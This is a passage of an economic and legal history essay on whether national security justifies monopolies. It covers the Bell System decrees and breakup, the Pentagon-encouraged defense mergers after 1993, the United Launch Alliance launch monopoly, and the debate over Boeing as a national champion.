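The decree made 7,820 patents, 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents, available to everyone. More than half had their main use outside telecommunications, because of Bell's war work and its commitment to basic science. Watzinger and colleagues used them to study how a dominant firm's patents affect other inventors. They took Bell patents published before the 1949 suit, so that it could not have influenced what Bell patented. They matched 4,533 of these with 70,180 patents that other inventors had obtained in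 the same year and technical class, and that later patents had cited equally often up to 1949. Then they counted how often other companies' new patents cited each group.

The two groups of patents drew almost the same number of citations until 1954. In May of that year Bell offered to license its patents, and from 1955 other companies cited the Bell patents more often. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years citations rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 percent among large, old companies. Citations are a rough measure of one invention building on another, partly because patent examiners add some of them, but examiners had no obvious reason to begin favoring Bell patents in 1955.

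Licensing helped only in industries where Bell did not also control the customers. In telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about, the researchers found no increase in innovation. A rival could now use Bell's technology for free, but the local Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made.

The antitrust suit also influenced Bell's handling of the transistor. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the suit let the commercial semiconductor industry "really get started" in the United States, and he linked Bell's liberal licensing to the founding of Texas Instruments' semiconductor business and of Shockley Semiconductor. Military electronics soon depended on such firms. The patent terms may have helped national security as much as keeping Bell whole, which was all the Defense Department had asked for.

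### Weinberger and Baxter

By the 1960s, other companies wanted to sell long-distance service and equipment. They could not reach customers without connecting to Bell's local networks, and they complained that Bell refused to connect them or did it badly. William McGowan, chairman of the long-distance company MCI, said his customers had to dial 22 digits to make a call. In November 1974 the Justice Department sued again, charging AT&T with illegally maintaining monopolies in telephone service and equipment. Bell then had about a million employees and more than 80 percent of each of its main markets.

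The trial opened in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president, and paused at once for settlement talks. On February 21 the new secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, wrote to Attorney General William French Smith that control of the country's strategic weapons relied heavily on "the only communications network in the United States" able to provide the necessary services. He asked the Justice Department not to accept any breakup that would disrupt it. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling 1983), a study by an army colonel who had managed military communications, reprints the letter. Weinberger later told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had urged the government to drop the suit. His deputy, Frank Carlucci, made the same request in writing on April 8 and warned of "severe problems".

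Smith and his deputy had past ties to AT&T and could not take part in the case, so the decision fell to William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division. Baxter, a law professor, believed that regulation gave companies like AT&T reasons to monopolize neighboring markets. He told reporters that he did not intend to "fold up my tent and go away" just because the Defense Department was worried, and admitted he had not known about Weinberger's February letter. The next day he said the government could probably satisfy both departments, but promised to litigate the case "to the eyeballs".

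The Defense Department set out its full reasoning in a study dated June 30, 1981. Its officials predicted that separating the local companies from the rest of Bell would cause "substantial harm" to defense and emergency communications. The military relied on Bell, as a regulated monopoly, to design the network to common standards, keep spare routes, and reroute or rebuild service after an attack or disaster. The officials argued that separate companies would lose the incentive to plan together for these needs, and that no contract could make up for the loss. They expected "a serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect", because effective network planning would eventually almost cease.

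This is a better argument than Wilson's because it explains how the harm would happen. Bell's rivals had little commercial reason to pay for spare capacity that only a war would use, and a company responsible for the whole route of a call can repair it without first arguing about who caused the failure. In one passage, the study objected to a split "with no provision" for the local companies to take part in common planning, but a settlement could supply that provision.

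### Where the study came from

AT&T's lawyers put the study before the court as evidence that the government itself opposed the breakup. Greene, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, held a hearing to find out who had written it. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981), he found that Defense officials had drafted the document but had relied "almost entirely" on AT&T for its technical parts. AT&T staff had attended at least three meetings, supplied a box of materials and given opinions on the effects of various kinds of breakup. They also reviewed the finished study and said they were well satisfied. No one at the Defense Communications Agency seemed to have the skills to check AT&T's data, and no one higher up had made a serious effort to do so before the study went to the president.

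Greene admitted the study because the Defense Department had held the same opinion since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. He gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study, but he did not conclude that it was wrong. He found nothing improper in AT&T's conduct, since the government had asked for its help, and criticized only the Defense officials.

The military had its own expertise in what it needed in a crisis. But whether a network with several owners could meet those needs was an engineering question, and the only engineers the military consulted in depth worked for AT&T, the defendant. The officials making the security claim in 1981 knew less about the network than the company whose monopoly they were defending, whereas Groves had known more about uranium than his critics, even though he drew the wrong conclusion.

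### The settlement

AT&T settled within a year. According to the website History of Computer Communications, the company feared that Congress would pass a law worse than Baxter's offer. Bolling adds that both sides had reason to worry about Greene's ruling. On January 8, 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local operating companies, which held about three-quarters of its assets. It regrouped them into seven regional companies. AT&T kept Western Electric, Bell Laboratories and the long-distance business, and the settlement lifted the 1956 ban on its entering other industries, including computers. The local companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and could not make equipment.

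The agreement partly addressed the Defense Department's concerns. It required the local companies to set up a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, and allowed them to share a central engineering organization. Defense officials replied in April that the contact point had no defined staff, money or authority, and that what remained of AT&T had no duty to meet military needs. They also warned that the government would need more people and money to do work that AT&T had always done for it. The Justice Department gave these objections about a third of a page in a 142-page response to public comments. It reasoned that the Defense Department was part of the government and so part of the plaintiff.

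Greene took them more seriously. He called the questions about the contact point's resources, funding and authority "legitimate subjects of concern" and said he would revisit them when AT&T submitted its plan of reorganization. But he also recalled Wilson's letter and wrote that the way AT&T had worked with the Justice and Defense Departments since the 1950s "does not instill confidence" that they had acted only in the public interest. He approved the settlement in August 1982 after the parties accepted several changes that strengthened the local companies. The breakup took effect on January 1, 1984.

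### A committee in place of an owner

Government and industry then built a substitute for the planning Bell had done alone. Three weeks after Greene entered the decree, Reagan's *Executive Order 12382* (1982) created the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), with up to thirty members from the industry. Members served without pay, and the Defense Department paid the committee's expenses, according to the order's text at the Reagan Library. The government could share unpublished information with the committee.

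The committee gives advice, and a separate body, the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications, handles emergencies. Industry and government worked out the idea for the center in 1982, and a second executive order set it up after the breakup. The IT Law Wiki's *National Coordinating Center for Communications* describes it as a joint operation to start, coordinate and restore the communications services that national security depends on. By February 2008 it included 44 companies and 24 government agencies, according to NSTAC.

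According to the 1981 study, no contractual arrangement could replace unified ownership. These bodies were between a contract and a merger. Rival companies planned with the government on one narrow subject and competed on everything else. Competitors who coordinate risk liability under the Sherman Act, but here the government organized the coordination. In Bolling's reading, the decree also protected the local companies' shared engineering organization from antitrust challenge.

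The limited evidence on how well this worked is favorable. In a letter printed in a 1998 anniversary volume by the National Communications System, the federal body for emergency communications, the White House praised the System's staff for restoring service quickly after natural disasters. *NSTAC 40th Anniversary* (2023), by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, counts the coordinating center among the committee's successes. Both are anniversary publications by the agencies concerned, not independent tests, and neither deals with the nuclear war that Weinberger had in mind. They do show that joint planning continued, and its end was what officials in 1981 had called the lethal effect.

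After the breakup, no single company was responsible for a call from one end to the other. Bolling considered this a loss and expected the military to spend years learning to deal with many suppliers. But he also wrote that there had never been more alternative routes for messages, and the foreword to his book suggests that competition might make strategic communications better than ever. A network with several owners is harder to coordinate but also harder to disable all at once. The Defense study had emphasized the difficulty of coordination, and it relied on technical advice from AT&T, which wanted the network to have one owner.

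### Innovation after the breakup

The effect on technology is easier to measure. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares the number of patents that inventors living in the United States filed in two groups of narrow Patent Office categories. The first group is 232 telecommunications categories, in each of which Bell had obtained at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, before the suit. The second is 6,144 similar categories within the same 75 broader classes. The paper measures how the gap between the groups changed from its level in 1981, the year before the settlement.

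Patenting in the telecommunications classes moved in step with patenting in the other classes through the 1970s. After 1981 it rose 19 percent relative to the others (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 31 percent). That is about 14 extra patents a year in each of the 75 telecommunications classes, or 1,065 a year in total, equal to 2.6 percent of all American patents at the time. The increase came from companies other than Bell, mostly ones that already held patents rather than newcomers. Patents also covered a wider range of technical approaches.

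Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the breakup's effect on Bell's own research by comparing Bell with a stand-in for a Bell that had never broken up. The stand-in blended the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric in the proportions that best matched Bell's count up to 1981. After the breakup, the Bell companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the stand-in, a drop of 24 percent. But they filed about 16 more a year of the patents that later inventors cited most, compared with an average of 42 or 43 before the breakup. The researchers think Arrow's effect had been holding Bell back, since a monopolist gains little by replacing its own products. For example, a Bell engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret for fear that people would talk less on the telephone if someone might be recording them.

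Several things besides the breakup changed in the early 1980s. New federal rules on data services took effect in 1980, and software became patentable in 1981. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents, the increase was still 16 percent. Telecommunications companies outside Bell also raised their research spending from about 4 to about 6 percent of sales, so they were not just patenting more of what they would have invented anyway. But engineers may have moved into telecommunications from the comparison fields, which would make the gap larger than the country's net gain. The results also stop in 1990, and patent counts don't measure how well the network would have performed in a war.

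Taken with the study of the 1956 decree, these results suggest that Bell's control of the buyers of telephone equipment mattered more than its control of the technology. Free patents did nothing for competition in telephone equipment while Bell's local companies bought almost everything from Western Electric. The share of equipment they bought from Western Electric fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, when they were independent. The number of American firms making telephone equipment grew from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

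### Bell Laboratories and the equipment makers

Defenders of the old Bell System have a stronger case on basic research. When AT&T founded Bell Laboratories in 1925, nobody knew which parts of science would be useful for communication, but the Bell System was large enough to expect that almost any discovery would be useful somewhere in its business. Telephone customers in effect paid for this research through their bills. Bell Labs scientists did work that won nine Nobel Prizes, and they invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. A company that could lose its customers next year has less reason to pay for such work, and other firms get much of the benefit.

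An essay in the Network Law Review, an academic journal on competition law, calls the breakup an "own goal" for American technology because it cut Bell Laboratories off from the revenue that had supported it. By the essay's account, the laboratory shrank and lost its world leadership in telecommunications, especially after AT&T spun it off in 1996.

Research at Bell Labs did not decline immediately after the breakup. In a 1989 article quoted by Watzinger and Schnitzer, *Fortune* reported that AT&T had raised its research budget from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, with about 10 percent of the laboratories' money still going to basic research. Watzinger and Schnitzer also count four Nobel Prizes for work done there between 1982 and 1990, but these are weak evidence that research stayed strong, because they largely went to people hired under the monopoly. The worst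 losses came after the years their study covers. The breakup probably contributed to them, because competition left AT&T with less money for research without a product in view. If the country wanted that research, though, it could have funded it from taxes without also paying for a monopoly that suppressed inventions such as the answering machine.

The fate of American equipment makers is the best evidence for the national champion argument. In 1996 AT&T spun off Lucent, which contained Bell Laboratories and most of Western Electric. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and the Finnish company Nokia bought the combined firm in 2016. The United States now has no large general supplier of mobile network equipment to rival Nokia, Sweden's Ericsson or China's Huawei. The breakup contributed directly to this by ending Western Electric's hold on the world's richest telephone market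 and letting foreign suppliers compete for it.

But Lucent was still a giant when AT&T spun it off twelve years after the breakup, and it suffered badly when the telecommunications boom collapsed after 2000. The Network Law Review essay itself names telecommunications equipment among the industries where Chinese firms advanced with the help of state subsidies and below-cost prices. An unbroken Bell System would have faced the same rivals abroad. At home, it could have kept an American supplier in business for the Pentagon by buying its products whether or not they were the best, but telephone customers would have paid for this. The legal scholar Tim Wu, in *Antitrust and Industrial Policy*, weighs the loss of the equipment makers against the online services that grew up once AT&T no longer controlled access to the network.

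## American defense and aircraft mergers since 1993

The Defense Department, which had opposed the breakup of one supplier in 1981, told a group of suppliers to merge in 1993. That year Les Aspin, President Clinton's first secretary of defense, and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest weapons companies to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, then head of Martin Marietta, recalls in WBUR's radio program *The last supper* (2023) that none of the guests knew why they were there. When he asked Aspin, Aspin said he would find out in about 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it.

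Perry showed the guests a graph of the industry. He said there were too many companies for the coming budget and some would go out of business. According to Mullins (2025) in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, he encouraged the companies to combine and save on overhead but did not say who should buy whom. Augustine named the evening the Last Supper. Soon afterwards, Perry told a trade journalist that most parts of the industry would shrink to a third of their mid-1980s peak size, according to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*.

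The argument for the mergers was about fixed costs. Suppose two companies each have an aircraft plant that costs $500 million a year to keep open, whatever it builds. If the Pentagon buys 100 aircraft a year from them, each aircraft carries $10 million of overhead. If orders fall to 40, each carries $25 million. Closing one plant cuts that to $12.5 million, although the Pentagon gains only if the surviving company passes on the saving.

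Perry also worried that if companies failed at random, the country might lose design teams and production lines that the military would need in the next war. The previous administration had foreseen the same mergers and kept out of them. In 1992 the Defense Department's head of acquisition, Donald Yockey, told executives that restructuring was inevitable and that the department should not dictate which companies survived. Clinton's officials thought the government had to step in to preserve critical skills.

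### Paying for the mergers

In July 1993 John Deutch, who had succeeded Yockey, wrote a memorandum saying that merging companies could bill the Pentagon for the costs of restructuring, such as laying off workers, closing plants and moving equipment. A contracting officer first had to find that the merger would lower the department's costs or preserve a critical capability. Critics called the policy "payoffs for layoffs".

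Deutch said he was only clarifying existing rules, and he did not announce the memorandum. In *Merger Mania*, Korb (1996) writes that Congress learned of it nine months later, when Martin Marietta tried to recover about $60 million of the $208 million it had paid for General Dynamics' space division. The department's contract managers had told Deutch that the regulations did not allow such payments. Under Yockey, they had refused Hughes Aircraft $112 million for a similar purchase.

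Korb, a former assistant secretary of defense, argued that companies would have merged without Pentagon money. Northrop had outbid Martin Marietta for Grumman and paid Grumman's shareholders nearly 40 percent above the market price. He also thought officials exaggerated the industry's decline by measuring it from the peak of the Reagan buildup. Defense spending fell 30 percent in real terms in the decade after 1985, but it had grown 55 percent in the five years before, so the 1995 total was still about 8 percent above 1980. Spending on weapons and equipment, which these companies depended on, had risen 116 percent and then fallen 60 percent, leaving it about 14 percent below 1980.

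Congress reacted by requiring a senior official to certify, from audited data, that each merger's savings would exceed its costs. For mergers after September 1996, the savings had to be at least twice the costs unless the merger preserved a critical capability. The subsidy may have made little difference. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1997) that, by the Pentagon's estimate, only 10 percent of the restructuring costs the Pentagon had paid by then resulted from the change in practice.

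According to GAO's *Restructuring Costs Paid, Savings Realized, and Means to Ensure Benefits* (1998), the Pentagon expected seven mergers to save it a net $3.3 billion between 1993 and 2000 and estimated that it had realized about $2.1 billion, almost two-thirds of it from the merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta. The auditors confirmed that restructuring had cut the companies' operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but some of those cuts would have happened without the mergers. For example, Lockheed Martin credited its merger with eliminating 1,153 support jobs at one division in 1995, but Lockheed alone had already planned to cut 849 jobs there. The auditors thought this claim might have overstated the year's savings by $170 million.

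Nobody could trace the savings into prices. The Navy bought 25 items of test equipment at $1,270,524 each before one merger and 25 more at $1,246,230 each afterwards, but neither the auditors nor the company could say how much of the difference came from the merger and how much from practice at making the equipment. The government was also slow to claim its share of the savings. Companies took about 21 months on average to reflect them in the rates they used for pricing, and in that time the Pentagon awarded them more than 600 fixed-price contracts and modifications worth $3.9 billion. Contracting officers rarely included a clause letting them reopen the price. One who did recovered $1.8 million of $48.5 million on a howitzer contract.

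### From 51 prime contractors to 5

A prime contractor deals directly with the government and hires other companies as suppliers. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) counts 51 aerospace and defense prime contractors at the start of the 1990s and five afterwards: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. It also gives the number of American contractors for each major type of weapon:

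| Weapon type | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The counts are rough. The two launch suppliers listed for 2020 are Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which had been selling launches to the government through a single joint company since 2006. SpaceX is missing from the list. Even so, most of the decline clearly came before 1998. By the time of the report, three sources supplied 90 percent of missiles.

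Mullins thinks the industry would have consolidated without the dinner. Foreign competition had been driving companies out of defense supply for years, and according to one study she cites, the number of suppliers in key sectors fell 67 percent between 1982 and 1987, during a military boom. She also cites research by Nayantara Hensel, which found that defense mergers followed the economy-wide merger rate more closely than they followed Pentagon spending. Another study she cites, by Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield, concluded that the industry would have consolidated with or without the Pentagon's approval.

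However, the timing is also consistent with the dinner having contributed to the mergers. The five largest contractors' share of contract spending stayed roughly flat for nine years, then began to climb quickly in 1994. Mullins concedes that the Pentagon's encouragement may have sped up the mergers and helped some of them avoid warranted antitrust challenges. Perry himself later said that the country would have been better off with more, smaller firms.

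### Less competition, similar costs

Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, used the mergers to test how concentration affects the government as a buyer. The five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000. The mergers affected some product markets far more than others, because a merger raised concentration only where both companies had been selling the same type of product. Carril and Duggan compared contracts in the more and less affected markets from 1985 to 2001.

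Competition fell in markets that became more concentrated. The estimates imply that if two companies that each held 10 percent of a market merged, the share of money awarded without competition or to a single bidder would rise by 7 percentage points. The share in cost-plus contracts, which repay a company's costs and add a fee, would rise by 5 points. Federal officials regard both kinds of contract as prone to waste.

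Carril and Duggan found no significant increase in what the Pentagon paid as defense companies merged. Spending in markets that became more concentrated fell relative to spending in other markets. The costs of major weapons programs run by merged companies did not diverge from those of programs run by companies that had not merged. Carril and Duggan infer that the government's power as a buyer kept the companies from raising prices, because it is the main or only customer in many of these markets, and a company that overcharges it one year must bid for its contracts again the next.

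This is good evidence against the simplest prediction, that fewer suppliers mean higher prices, at least over a few years. But the data end in 2001, and they cannot show what designs a missing competitor would have offered or whether the survivors could expand in a war. The explanation also limits how widely the finding applies, because few monopolists outside the arms business sell mainly to one customer that can inspect their books.

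### What the Pentagon advised

The antitrust agencies decide whether to challenge a defense merger, but they ask the Defense Department for its view. None of the five outcomes below went against the department's advice, where that advice is known.

| Deal | Defense Department's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, 1997 | In favor | Cleared |
| Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, 1998 | Against | Justice Department sued; companies gave up |
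| General Dynamics and Newport News, 2001 | Against | Did not go ahead |
| Boeing and Lockheed Martin launch businesses, 2006 | In favor, despite expecting higher prices | Allowed, with rules of conduct |
| Lockheed Martin and Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | General call that February for closer merger review | FTC sued; Lockheed gave up |

The FTC's decision to clear Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas agreed with the national champion argument, but that alone does not prove the argument influenced it. The merger looked unlawful at first because Boeing made about 60 percent of the world's large airliners and was buying one of its only two rivals. The FTC cleared the deal after interviewing more than forty airlines, which told it almost unanimously that McDonnell Douglas no longer mattered in the airliner market. The company had underinvested for decades, and most airlines would not consider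 its planes. Boeing (1997) put McDonnell Douglas's share of new sales in 1996 at 4 percent.

Four of the five commissioners denied that they were creating a national champion. They wrote that they had no power to approve harmful mergers for the sake of trade, and that the national champion argument was "almost certainly a delusion" because the best way to raise exports was to make American companies compete. The Defense Department had written that enough competition would remain in defense. The FTC reached the same result through its own analysis, which included a finding that the two companies were unlikely to compete for any future fighter contract.

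While the European Commission was reviewing Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas, the US Defense and Justice Departments warned it on July 13, 1997, that blocking the merger could harm important American defense interests (European Commission, 1997). They added that McDonnell Douglas's airliner business, if sold separately, would probably not survive as a maker of new aircraft. The Commission approved the merger at the end of the month, after Boeing gave up exclusive supply contracts with three American airlines and agreed to license some patents.

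Lockheed Martin, the largest contractor, had agreed that same July to buy Northrop Grumman for about $11.6 billion. This time the Pentagon opposed the merger, and in March 1998 the Justice Department sued to block it. Northrop still had a profitable aircraft business, according to the Department of Defense (1998), which concluded that selling off parts of the merged company would not resolve its concerns. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Goes to Court to Block Lockheed Martin's Purchase* (1998), the two were the only makers of airborne early warning radar and two of only three companies able to lead the building of advanced combat aircraft. Together they would have received almost 28 percent of the Pentagon's budget for procurement and research. Lockheed would also have made parts that its rivals needed, and could have sold them on bad terms.

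CNN Money's *Lockheed calls off merger* (1998) reported that Lockheed offered to sell up to $1 billion of assets and argued that the merged company would have less than a quarter of the defense electronics market. Lockheed abandoned the deal in July. The Justice Department's complaint had quoted Defense Secretary William Cohen's letter against the merger, so Lockheed would have had to persuade a judge that the Defense Department had misjudged the military's interests.

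The Pentagon took the same side in 2001, when General Dynamics tried to buy Newport News Shipbuilding. That would have put all of the country's nuclear shipbuilding in one company. Northrop Grumman bought Newport News instead.

### A launch monopoly

In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin announced a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), to combine their rocket businesses. They were the only two companies that could launch the government's medium and heavy satellites. Moiseyev (2006), in *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*, a letter from the FTC's staff to the Pentagon, said that the venture "unambiguously will create a monopoly". The companies promised to save about $150 million a year on infrastructure that the government planned to subsidize at nearly $550 million a year, but Moiseyev doubted that a monopolist would pass on much of the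 savings. He did not expect a new competitor to solve the problem within two years, because developing a rocket cost more than $1 billion and officials with a $1 billion satellite to launch wanted a supplier with a record. He named SpaceX, then a young rocket company, as one firm that might try.

The Department of Defense (2006) conceded nearly all of this. It told the FTC that, on the most negative view, the venture would almost certainly raise prices over the long term and reduce innovation, and the promised savings did not make up for the lost competition. But it said the security benefits "clearly outweigh the loss of competition".

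Its argument began with national policy, which required the Pentagon to keep two families of rocket, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed's Atlas V, so that a failure in one would not keep the military out of space. After a failure, a rocket stayed on the ground for seven months on average and sometimes for almost two years. The commercial launch market had collapsed, and neither company flew often enough to keep its crews in practice. Data on older rockets from 1973 to 2003 showed that failures became less likely as launches became more frequent. One workforce flying both rockets would therefore fly more often and fail less, and it could share parts without negotiating. When a Delta IV battery had a design problem, Lockheed had a battery that would solve it, but the two companies spent more than two months on the contract.

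This is the most careful protective monopoly argument in the defense cases. The Pentagon identified the harm, explained how the merger would reduce it, and relied on a failure rate that anyone could check later. It also acknowledged the merger's drawbacks. The weakest passage was its explanation for opposing the Newport News deal, which offered similar gains in skill and workforce. The Pentagon said only that merging the shipyards would not have improved a critical factor in the same way.

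The FTC alleged that United Launch Alliance (ULA), the rocket venture between Boeing and Lockheed, would violate the Clayton Act, but voted five to none to allow it under a settlement. The settlement did not address the loss of competition between the two rocket makers, because the Pentagon had concluded that the security benefits were greater. It addressed only side effects, requiring ULA to treat all satellite makers equally, Boeing and Lockheed to give rival launch companies fair consideration, and all three to protect competitors' confidential information. Critics complained that the FTC had accepted the Pentagon's conclusion without verifying it.

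Three commissioners replied in 2007 that it had not needed to. Kovacic (2007) argues in *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic* that national security shows up as price, quality or innovation, which antitrust agencies already know how to measure, so it is not a separate factor. He says agencies should normally insist on at least two suppliers for every weapon, but in this case too few launches remained to keep two teams proficient, which matters for reliability, a kind of quality. His method lets an agency test a security claim without a new legal defense. It works less well when the benefit goes to people who are not customers, as when a merger lowers the risk that a dangerous technology will leak.

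The Pentagon can claim success on reliability, since ULA did not lose a military satellite in its first decade. The Atlas V and Delta IV also had good records before the merger, though on far fewer flights. The 2006 warnings about price look right, although there are no agreed figures. At a Senate hearing in March 2014, Musk put ULA's average price at about $380 million a launch, and ULA's chief executive put it at $225 million. Part of the dispute was over how to count the money the Air Force paid ULA separately to keep its crews and launch sites ready.

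SpaceX sued the Air Force that spring over a large order placed with ULA without competition. The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket for military satellites in May 2015, and a year later gave the company its first contract to launch one, a navigation satellite, for $82.7 million. That was about 40 percent below the Air Force's estimate, and ULA had not bid. In April 2025 the Space Force divided its most demanding launches among three companies, giving SpaceX 28 missions for $5.9 billion, ULA 19 for $5.4 billion and Blue Origin seven for $2.4 billion. SpaceX's missions average roughly $210 million each and ULA's $280 million, though the missions are not identical.

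Moiseyev's staff correctly predicted that entry would take much longer than two years, but the monopoly was not as durable as they expected. This was partly because the Pentagon and the FTC had kept the market formally open to newcomers. SpaceX also had customers that ULA lacked, including NASA's cargo program and commercial satellite operators. Competition then provided the protection that the Pentagon had attributed to the merger. A single owner with two rockets can cover the failure of one rocket, but not its own failure. When ULA's new Vulcan rocket ran late, the Space Force moved navigation satellites onto SpaceX rockets.

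### Missiles after 2022

In January 2022 the FTC sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Aerojet Rocketdyne for $4.4 billion. Aerojet was the last independent American supplier of key missile components, chiefly rocket motors. Khan (2024), who led the FTC at the time, said in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* that the deal would have let Lockheed cut off rival missile makers and raise the price the government paid. Lockheed abandoned the deal in February. That month the Pentagon, which had invited contractors to merge in 1993, promised to support the antitrust agencies whenever a merger threatened its interests. In July 2023 another contractor, L3Harris, bought Aerojet. L3Harris made fewer complete missiles than Lockheed, so it had less to gain from withholding motors from other missile makers.

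The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake* objects to treating defense like other markets. Defense has one customer, which must be certain of uninterrupted supply. A new submarine builder would need billions of dollars before it delivered anything, so blocking a merger does not bring in new competitors.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States could not quickly replace the weapons it sent to Ukraine. Khan noted that only one company made the rocket motor for the Javelin antitank missile. One foundry made the titanium castings for a howitzer. In 2021 an explosion in Louisiana had destroyed the only plant in North America that made black powder, which the military uses in mortar shells, artillery rounds and Tomahawk missiles. Production of the main Patriot interceptor, Lockheed's PAC-3 MSE, reached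 only about 600 a year in 2025.

Mullins thinks consolidation gets too much of the blame. The government closed its own ammunition plants after each war and had to reopen them for the next one. Between 1990 and 2001, the number of government ammunition facilities fell from 28 to 13, and the number run by contractors fell from 163 to 69. Companies adopted just-in-time production, which keeps few spare parts, and Pentagon contracts did not pay for idle capacity. On this account, even a dozen missile makers would have cut their spare capacity, because none could have charged for it. This is a persuasive explanation for the loss of factory capacity, but it does not explain the reliance on single suppliers, where one fire or bankruptcy can stop production of a whole line of weapons. The Last Supper's logic of eliminating duplicate plants made that reliance more likely.

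The Pentagon has since tried to increase production capacity and widen its choice of suppliers. In a March 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pushed programs toward commercial methods of buying software, and that November he announced an acquisition overhaul that called for programs to keep two qualified sources of critical components into early production. In January 2026 Lockheed agreed to raise Patriot interceptor output from about 600 a year to 2,000 over seven years. The same month the Pentagon agreed to invest $1 billion in a missile business that L3Harris was building around Aerojet's rocket motors. The investment should increase motor production, but it also gives the government a financial interest in one of the suppliers it is meant to keep competing.

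### Khan, Boeing and the national champion

Khan told the story of the black powder plant in a March 2024 speech at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The speech was about the claim that America must protect its dominant technology companies to stay ahead in artificial intelligence, and Boeing was her main cautionary example. In the 1990s a White House adviser had called Boeing the "de facto national champion". She argued that once Boeing had no domestic rival, it spent less on research than Airbus, let quality slip, treated its engineers as a cost and became a point of leverage for foreign governments.

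Khan was speaking after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and two months after a panel blew out of another MAX in flight. Dorothy Robyn, who had served on Clinton's National Economic Council, replied in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Lina Khan's Defective Critique of Boeing as "National Champion"*. Robyn wrote that Boeing had not escaped competition. Airbus had a third of the world market in 1997, twice its share a decade earlier, and kept gaining. Boeing declined while its main competitor grew stronger, the reverse of what Khan's theory predicts.

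Robyn also argued that the world has tended to support about two airliner makers, because a new airliner costs so much to develop and gets so much cheaper to build with practice. European governments had paid to ensure that Airbus would be one of them, so the United States would end up with one. In her account, McDonnell Douglas was finished as an airliner company, and the merger was about defense. The Pentagon wanted to save the company's military skills and create a stronger rival to Lockheed Martin.

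Robyn is right about the market, and the FTC's findings in 1997 support her. But competition from one rival may discipline a company only weakly. An airline unhappy with Boeing can turn only to Airbus, where it may wait years for delivery, and its pilots' training and spare parts are specific to the planes it already owns. Airbus's success did not stop Boeing's managers from cutting corners, and Boeing stayed in business afterward.

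Another explanation Robyn finds plausible is that McDonnell Douglas executives, trained in defense contracting and finance, displaced Boeing's engineers and changed how the company worked. If so, the merger harmed quality through management rather than lost competition, and no market share calculation would have revealed it. The FTC had examined whether McDonnell Douglas still constrained Boeing's prices, and its review was not designed to assess how McDonnell Douglas would change Boeing.

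The Lexington Institute's *Lina Khan's "National Champions" Canard* replied with a defense of large companies. It argued that only large, experienced companies have both the means and the incentive to compete with China in technologies as expensive as AI and chipmaking, where one factory can cost $20 billion. This is Schumpeter's argument, and it does not address Khan's point that a large company may also use its position to protect its existing products. Wu compares four American industries and finds more growth and innovation in computing and telecommunications, where the government brought major antitrust cases, than in aerospace and cars, where it mostly did not. Four industries are too few to separate the effect of antitrust from other differences among them, and software is easier to enter than aircraft manufacturing under any policy.

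Khan's third charge, about leverage, is the most relevant to whether a champion serves the country that protects it. During the McDonnell Douglas purchase, Boeing's directors met in Beijing, and the company pressed Congress to stop reviewing China's trading rights every year, a change that would help it win Chinese orders. Khan said China tied its orders to American decisions on sending warships to the Taiwan Strait and exporting technology. Robyn answered that it was naive to think Washington would have given way on Taiwan, but she did not dispute the lobbying.

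## Siemens and Alstom: the European rail merger blocked in 2019

In September 2017, Siemens of Germany, which makes the ICE high-speed train, and Alstom of France, which makes the TGV, agreed to combine their rail businesses. According to DW, Siemens would own half the shares, while Alstom's chief executive would run the merged company from France. The French and German governments backed the deal. Supporters called it an "Airbus of rail", after the European company that government support had made one of the world's two large airliner makers.

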